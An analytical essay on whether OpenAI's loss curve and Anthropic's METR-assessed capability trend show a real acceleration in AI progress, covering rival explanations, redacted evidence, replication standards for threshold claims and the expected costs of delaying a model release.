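OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in November 2026 and proposed that developers use loss as one basis for common limits on the pace of progress. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a kinked line to them. In that fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

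Before the breakpoint, the loss fell by roughly 0.08 in almost four years, raising the typical probability of the right token by about 8%. In the nine months after it, the loss fell by a further 0.12, raising that probability by about 12%. Loss is a continuous measure, so a pass mark could not have created this acceleration.

The ratio of 7.1 is much less certain than the faster fall, because the denominator is so small that a minor correction changes the ratio a lot.

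| Earlier slope, per year | Later slope, per year | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 0.156 | 9.8 | 0.140 |
| 0.022 | 0.156 | 7.1 | 0.134 |
| 0.030 | 0.156 | 5.2 | 0.126 |
| 0.039 | 0.156 | 4.0 | 0.117 |

The third row differs from the second by an extra fall of only 0.03 in loss over almost four years. That lowers the ratio by more than a quarter but changes the difference between the slopes by 6%. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's own range for the ratio is about 4 to 10, depending on how it fits the trend. The difference in slopes, about 0.13 a year, is a better number to quote.

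A change of tokenizer could easily produce an error of 0.03. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. Suppose the loss was 0.5 per token and the new tokenizer packed 6% more text into each token. The loss per token would rise by 0.03 even if the model predicted as well as before. That would hide some of the progress before 2026 and make the ratio too high. But the switch came in 2024, so it can't have caused a kink in 2026.

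GPT-4.5 makes the change harder to date. By Mowshowitz's reading of the figures, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and began to fall with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, whose loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, released more than a year later. A plot of record-setting models would therefore show a drop in early 2025, then no progress until a model beat GPT-4.5. On a line through all the models, GPT-4.5 is an outlier and the change comes in February 2026.

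Because the breakpoint was chosen from the same 13 points, the kink also needs stronger evidence than one fixed in advance. By Davies's method, it would need to at least halve the squared error of a straight line. Even then, a smooth curve that steepens through 2025 and 2026 might fit the data as well as a kink, and the nine months since February are a short time in which to distinguish them.

METR left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. This was a cautious choice, because that model's loss is lower still.

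The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the more basic worry that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. The test text is code, and recent models have trained with more emphasis on code, so they might have improved more on code than on other text. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact but accepts that it could be.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov calculated the loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models (which anyone can download) on web text, code and miscellaneous text written after the models' training data ended. The three losses were strongly correlated, and the choice between them made little difference to the main result. This makes Ord's worry less likely to be the full explanation, but these are other companies' models, and OpenAI may have shifted towards code more sharply. OpenAI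 could test this directly by publishing the same 13 models' losses on ordinary prose.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents it alongside OpenAI's. According to Techkoll's summary of a METR update, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may come from earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling and OpenAI's was fairly flat. If both companies' losses were now falling by 0.156 a year and Anthropic's had previously fallen by 0.06 a year, Anthropic's ratio of current to earlier pace would be 2.6, even though both companies had the same current pace. The two companies test on different text, so their losses can't be compared directly.

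### Why loss bends and the capability indices don't

If pretraining suddenly improved in February 2026, the models should have become more capable too. But neither ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a break at that time. METR's capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers the MCI.

On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Models differ in how well they predict text, which is measured by loss, and in how well they use a long output to work through a problem. Models can write at length when tested for ECI and MCI, so both abilities raise their scores. METR thinks the balance between the two abilities has varied across OpenAI's models over time.

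OpenAI's ECI scores before 2026 fit this well. They rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, while the loss fell by only about 0.05. Most of the gain came with reasoning models. In Epoch AI's data, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and o3 scored 147.1 the following April. Companies teach models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning after pretraining, and Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on it. Techkoll, citing the same article, reports that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in ECI with almost no change in loss.

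Ivanov's analysis predicts each open-weight model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date. Between January 2025 and July 2026, ECI rose 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier rose 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress didn't show up in loss.

METR's explanation is less convincing for 2026 itself, because it requires gains from reasoning to have slowed at about the time that pretraining sped up, unless loss on OpenAI's code contributes very little to ECI. Suppose OpenAI's ECI had been rising 14 points a year, with 1 point from lower loss and 13 from better use of long outputs. If the contribution from loss then grows sevenfold, the other part has to shrink from 13 to 7 for the total to stay at 14. If loss had contributed 2 points at the start, the other part would have to shrink to zero. A company that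 moved staff and computing power from reinforcement learning to pretraining might see this pattern, but so far it is an assumption.

Evaluators could test this fairly easily by giving OpenAI's models the same benchmarks while allowing only a short answer and no written reasoning. If METR is right, those scores should accelerate in early 2026 even though ECI doesn't. If they don't accelerate either, the artefact Ord worries about becomes more likely.

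### Three explanations and their predictions

AI assistance is the most discussed explanation. METR thinks AI probably accounted for most of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

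The interviews give this some support. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

The timing of OpenAI's loss curve fits this explanation poorly. dprkay guesses that improvements in pretraining methods take three to six months to reach a finished model. If so, the models released in February 2026 drew on research from the second half of 2025, when METR thinks other factors were still important, at least at Anthropic.

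In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's assessment with a competing explanation, based on looking at each company's ECI scores separately. The industry-wide acceleration of 2024 was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up that year but had one of about the same size in late 2025, with a roughly straight trend before and after it. The frontier appeared to double its pace twice because each company doubled its own pace once and Anthropic, whose earlier slope had been slightly higher, then took the lead.

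On this view, large-scale reasoning training may have caused the kink at Anthropic, a year after the 2024 speed-up that Epoch AI's April study had already linked to such training. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 kink, because agents weren't good enough then. If reasoning training explains both kinks, there is less need for a new cause. However, the argument relies on the timing and shape of the kinks, and the data for each company are sparse. It also can't explain OpenAI's loss curve, since reasoning training leaves pretraining loss almost unchanged.

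Another possible cause is a backlog of pretraining improvements that were released all at once. This fits the long flat stretch in OpenAI's loss, because the company had less reason to put each new pretraining method into a product while it was getting large gains from reasoning. The loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year from 2022 to November 2026. Research could have advanced at that steady rate while the released models lagged behind and then caught up. The graph plots loss against release date, so improvements released together can look like a sudden advance in research.

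The explanations predict different things for 2027, assuming that each is the main cause:

| Explanation | AECI | OpenAI's loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up research | Rises faster than 29 points a year and keeps steepening | Keeps falling by at least 0.156 a year |
| Reasoning training reached each company at a different time | Stays near 29 points a year, with no second kink | No prediction |
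| A backlog of pretraining improvements | Slows once the newer pretraining methods are in use | Slows to perhaps 0.04 a year |

Two of these could easily be true together, such as later reasoning training at Anthropic and a backlog at OpenAI, and AI assistance could add to either. dprkay guesses that the mixture changed over time, with progress running at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reaching twice the old rate only recently. Progress would then have risen from about 22 to 30 points a year within one year, and a line with a single kink would average the two rates together.

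Evidence from other companies could separate the first two explanations. If nostalgebraist is right, a developer that expands reasoning training late should get one doubling soon afterwards, even if its researchers use little AI. If AI assistance is the main cause, the doubling should come when researchers start relying on capable agents, and it should extend to skills that reasoning training doesn't target.

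### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that the details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR lists what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are, but they can't examine the removed evidence.

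METR's access included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. These data could help distinguish between the explanations above. For instance, if Anthropic had greatly expanded reinforcement learning in mid-2025, that would support nostalgebraist's explanation. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

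dprkay points to at least one rival explanation that readers cannot evaluate. In the assessment, an Anthropic researcher favours an explanation based on a non-AI factor, but the company redacted what that factor was. People outside the company therefore cannot work out what it predicts or check whether OpenAI had it too.

Publishing everything might not have produced agreement. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews and didn't test the unreleased models itself. According to Brinsa, METR thinks readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

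OpenAI's curve has a similar but smaller problem. The loss values are public, but the test text is private code, so no one else can repeat the measurement or check whether the text favours recent models.

### Verdict on each check

| Check | Anthropic: AECI rising faster since October 2025 | OpenAI: loss falling faster since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Passed on direction: every difficulty assumption gives a ratio above 1, and public ECI agrees | Passed for loss, which has no pass mark; failed as a sign of faster progress overall, because ECI and MCI show no break |
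| Sampling | Undecidable: wide error bars, and some models may share the same pretraining | Undecidable: 13 models and a small test set made only of code |
| Break test | Undecidable: a jump at Mythos with a smaller change in slope also fits | Passed for a steeper fall; undecidable for a sharp break in February |
| Search correction | Failed: the 95% interval ignores the choice of breakpoint and models | Undecidable: the breakpoint comes from the same few points as the slopes |
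| Constants | Undecidable: the data can't place the ratio above or below 2 | Failed: the ratio of 7.1 could be anything from 4 to 10 |
| Mechanism | Undecidable: the evidence that could separate the explanations is redacted | Undecidable: a backlog and faster research both fit so far |
| Replication | Undecidable until Anthropic's 2027 models arrive | Undecidable: Anthropic's loss shows a similar but weaker change |

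## Replicating and reporting a threshold claim

No one has yet replicated either of the two accelerations. "Replication" can mean anything from rerunning a script to training a new generation of models, and different kinds of replication reveal different errors.

| Level | What changes | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-analysis | Only the analysis | Mistakes in code or curve fitting, a metric that creates the jump, an uncorrected search | A lucky training run, gaps between model sizes |
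| Retraining | The seed | A breakpoint that moves from run to run | A flaw in the data or settings that all the runs share |
| New models | The data, architecture or scale | A result that holds for only one model family | A flaw in a benchmark that everyone uses |

Re-analysis is worth doing because people often get different answers from the same instructions. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) compared independent implementations of one protocol, all with the same seed. They should have produced identical curves, but did so for only 13 of 71 combinations of dataset and model. The fitted exponent varied by about 14% on average, because the protocol didn't specify details such as how to handle missing values. For ten combinations the spread was 30% or more, which probably means some of the code had bugs.

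Retraining a model with a different random seed can reverse a conclusion. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether language models benefit from a short initial stage of training on artificial sequences. With three seeds at 3 billion parameters, the average benchmark score rose consistently, by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The effect on BLiMP, a test of grammar, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a team with one seed could have reported either harm or benefit.

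Testing more model families can show that a claim is less general than it looked. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested whether larger models are more consistent at describing the structure of a prompt. In one family the larger model was much less consistent, in another it was slightly more consistent, and in the third there was no clear difference. The paper therefore claims only that scaling up can reduce consistency, not that it generally does.

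### What scaling papers leave out

Outsiders can't re-analyse a threshold claim without the data behind it. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and counted how many supplied each type of information.

| Information | Papers, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| Description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
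| Description of the evaluation | 29 |
| Description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved models | 17 |

For the other 34 papers, a sceptic would have to read the data off a graph, as Besiroglu and colleagues did with the Chinchilla paper's. Most of the papers that reported how many data points they used had fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

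Li and colleagues then refitted three datasets (the recovered Chinchilla runs, those of Porian and colleagues, and their own) to see which omissions matter. Two of their results bear directly on critical ratios:

- When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fit recommended a ratio below 18 for large budgets. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it recommended a ratio above 22. The range of ratios tested had largely decided the answer.
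- When they started the fitting program from Chinchilla's published constants, it returned nearly the same constants. A search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit elsewhere.

They also tried the formula from OpenAI's 2020 paper, but it repeatedly gave a single piece of data as the amount to train on. They suspect the paper left out details needed to make the formula work.

Better software can solve part of this problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei divide the possible values of a formula's constants into boxes and calculate the smallest error that any fit in each box could have. The program discards boxes that can't contain a better fit than the best found so far and splits the others, until it can prove that no other fit is much better. On four published datasets, the standard method's fit had an error 2% to 180% above the true minimum. Even a perfect search leaves some ambiguity. In artificial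 data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 75.

### How well scaling results carry over

A smooth curve on one set of models may not be smooth on another. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They called a task predictable if its scores closely followed a simple function of pretraining loss, such as

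score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable in this sense. On the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. Only the sudden jumps resemble a threshold, so the study doesn't show that 61% of tasks have one.

Small changes in the setup altered the trends. On the question-answering test CoQA, models trained on the text collection RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another collection, C4, when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the order reversed.

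*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) had tested ten of the same tasks, partly on models trained on the same text. Three of the ten scaled differently in the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first study, which offered fewer answer choices, and followed a clean trend in the second. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

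Differences in training data may explain some of these reversals. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work in which loss corresponded to ability across changes in scale, architecture and even tokenizer, provided the training data stayed the same. Anyone who states a threshold as a value of loss should therefore name the training dataset.

Forecasts of loss itself have been more accurate. The Marin project released Delphi, an open collection of models, in 2026, and its team registered a forecast before the largest run finished. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, which had used 300 times less compute than the run. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a curve to models of particle collisions and predicted the loss of five larger models, which used up to 113 times the compute, to within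 0.7%.

The choice of curve still matters. *Meta Models* (2026) puts the Delphi team's average error over seven large runs at 0.018 nats. Chinchilla's formula, fitted to the smaller Delphi runs, was off by 0.149 nats on average.

Forecasts of task scores don't extrapolate as far. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tried to predict how often the largest Pythia model would solve problems on one benchmark. The forecasts were useful only when they included models with at least about 1% of that model's compute.

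Two later methods improve on this. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to extend curves of past scores, without assuming a formula. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, versus 3.6 for an S-shaped curve. So a task can be irregular by the 2025 definition and still be predictable. But average error is a poor measure of how well a method predicts rare jumps, since missing one by 50 points would add only about 0.8 points to an average over 66 tasks.

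*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses jumps more directly by giving small models hints, so that they score above zero on problems they can't solve unaided, and tracking how accuracy changes with hint level and scale. Delphi's largest model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. The hinted forecast came within 3 points of that score using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. An ordinary scaling curve predicted only about half the true score, so someone relying on it might have announced a new threshold. The largest model already existed, so this was a test on past data rather than a prediction.

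### Public model suites

Few laboratories can afford to train fifty models to check someone else's claim, but several groups have released models they can use. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) supplied nine of the ten seeds at each of the five Pythia sizes that Baherwani and colleagues used. Each of the 50 runs has 154 checkpoints, so researchers can check whether a change during training happens at the same point in every run.

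Accuracy began to improve after about 1,000 updates, or 2 billion tokens, at every model size and with almost every seed. That is close to the window in which Olsson and colleagues had seen induction heads form. Only two runs stood out as abnormal, both at 410 million parameters, and their loss had spiked during training. A team that trained a single model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting one of them.

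Two models of the same size, trained with different seeds, had similar accuracy but only moderate agreement on individual questions, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A claim about a benchmark average may therefore replicate even when a claim about a particular type of question does not.

| Suite | Parameters | Seeds | Operations in the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | 14 million to 410 million | 10 at every size | 7 × 10²⁰ |
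| DataDecide | 4 million to 1 billion | 3 at every size, but below 1 billion two of them stop a quarter of the way through training | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Delphi | up to 25 billion | 3 at 10²¹ and 10²² operations, 1 at 10²³ | 10²³ |

DataDecide's strength is variety, with 25 text collections and 1,050 models. Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation between seeds could reach 2 points of accuracy at 1 billion parameters. With a standard deviation that large, two runs of the same recipe differ by more than 5 points about one time in 13. Other researchers already combine the suites. For example, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses all three suites as sets of models that differ only in their seed.

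Older suites are smaller, and not every run in them is usable. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used a public set of GPT-2 models with five seeds at each of two sizes and left out one seed because of a known fault in the larger model.

The suites are least helpful at the scales where claims about emergent abilities begin. According to the Delphi page, accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ operations, and PolyPythias and DataDecide both stop short of that. On four of the eight benchmarks in PolyPythias, including ARC Challenge, every model scored near chance. Delphi includes larger runs, but it has only one seed at its largest scale, and that run used about a third of GPT-3's compute. Another group trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, which would have filled part of this gap, but van der Wal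 and colleagues report that the saved copies aren't public.

### A reporting standard

Li and colleagues end with a checklist that covers the formula, the training setup, data collection and fitting. It doesn't cover seeds, or tasks and metrics that researchers tried and left out, and a threshold claim depends on both. The standard below adds them, and its right-hand column shows example entries for an invented claim that a model family called Larch suddenly learns to solve scheduling puzzles.

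| Item | Reason | Entry for Larch |
|---|---|---|
| The claim as a number, with an interval | No result can contradict a word like "suddenly" | Success rises by 72 points (95% interval 56 to 88) between 2 × 10²⁰ and 4 × 10²⁰ operations |
| All metrics and tasks tried | Readers need the count to correct for the search | 14 tasks and 3 metrics; one task jumps, on all 3 metrics; corrected p-value 1% |
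| Raw outputs | Anyone can rescore them without retraining | 52 models' answers to 2,000 puzzles, with the probability of each correct solution |
| Scale grid | A wide gap can make a gradual climb look like a step | Eight sizes from 2.5 × 10¹⁹ to 3.2 × 10²¹ operations, each double the last, all with the same data mixture |
| Seeds | One lucky run can create a jump or move it | Ten at each of the four middle sizes and three at the others; at 4 × 10²⁰, nine runs score about 85% and one scores 15% |
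| Fitted alternatives | Smooth improvement might explain the data | Loss at the four smallest sizes implies 15% at 4 × 10²⁰, where the runs average 78%; a steep S-shaped curve fits as well as a step |
| A dated prediction that could fail | Nobody can adjust it after seeing the result | By 30 June 2027, ten runs of the next Larch family, trained on new text, will average under 20% at 2 × 10²⁰ and over 60% at 4 × 10²⁰ |

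Given the row on alternatives, Larch's developers can say that most of the rise happens within less than one doubling of compute, but not that the rise is a true step. If a claim relies on extrapolation, this row should also give the range of forecasts from every curve that fits nearly as well as the best one.

The cutoff of 60% in the last row allows for three failed runs in ten, since a fourth would lower the average to 57%. If one run in ten fails in the long run, the prediction has about a 1% chance of missing through bad luck. But one failure in ten runs is also consistent with a true failure rate of one in four, which would raise the chance of a miss to 22%. The developers should train more seeds before the deadline to estimate the failure rate more precisely. All 52 original runs together take about 3 × 10²² operations, less than a third of Delphi's largest run.

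A prediction also needs a rule for what happens if nobody trains the next model. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) lists 213 forecasts that its researchers made about their own experiments, most with probabilities. Of these, 110 came true, 75 did not, and 28 couldn't be scored because the experiment never ran or the forecast no longer applied. The paper counts near misses as misses, including a forecast with a 55% chance that three seeds would average at least 97.3, when they averaged 97.20. If the next Larch model is cancelled, the claim should remain unreplicated.

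### When only one company can run the experiment

At the largest scales, outsiders can't retrain the model, and even the developer may have only one run. An outside auditor can still re-analyse the data and, given a full list of training runs and tests, check whether the developer left out any that showed no jump.

An audit works only if readers learn what the auditor found, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had considered most informative. The company and the auditor could agree in advance on figures that the company must publish whatever they show, such as the number of runs, the number of metrics tried and the interval. If the scales are secret, the company could give them as multiples of its smallest run.

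Analysts can come close to making a real prediction from old results if some of the scores are held back from them. The developer gives an auditor the scores of its largest model, and analysts who haven't seen them fit curves to the scores of the smaller models. The analysts file forecasts with and without a threshold, and then the auditor reveals the largest model's scores. This doesn't work with analysts who have used that model or heard how good it is. Auditors should also withhold some test questions from the developer so that it can't train later models on them.

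If two teams analyse the scores separately, they are less likely to let mistakes or convenient choices affect the result. How much their results differ also gives a rough measure of uncertainty that ordinary intervals leave out. If measurement error in a slope is 10% and different analyses vary by a further 14%, as in the study of tabular data, the combined error is about 17%.

Particle physics has a stronger form of independence. ATLAS and CMS have separate detectors, staff and software, and record different collisions. Two teams that study the same company's scores rely on the same training runs, so their agreement can't rule out a lucky run. Two companies could come closer to the physics standard by running the same tests on their own models and exchanging results only after both had finished their analysis.

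A claim that passes these checks is good evidence about one company's models, but not yet of a general threshold.

### The cost of delay and the cost of a false alarm

Safety decisions often can't wait for a replication. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company's new model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that a replication would take two months and produce the correct result. In arbitrary units, lasting restrictions on the model cause a loss of 10, and withholding it for two months causes a loss of 1. If the model has crossed the threshold, unrestricted use does harm worth 50, including 10 in the first two months.

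| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ignore the claim | 0.3 × 50 = 15 |
| Restrict the model permanently at once | 10 |
| Replicate while the model stays in use, then restrict it if necessary | 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 6 |
| Withhold the model during the replication, then restrict it if necessary | 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 |

With these losses, temporarily withholding the model has the lowest expected loss for any probability between 10% and 90%. Evidence too weak to establish a threshold can therefore be strong enough to justify a short delay. If the replication took a year, the loss from the delay would be 6 and the total would rise to 9, almost as much as the loss from restricting the model at once. Re-analysis is worth doing first because it may expose a false alarm within days.

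The result depends heavily on the assumed harm. If that harm were 5 instead of 50, ignoring the claim would have the lowest expected loss, at 1.5. People who agree about the statistics can still disagree about whether to delay a release, and a company that loses sales during the delay has a reason to choose the lower figure. A safety policy can limit this problem if, before anyone sees the model's results, it sets the trigger for a delay, the length of the delay and the evidence needed to end it.
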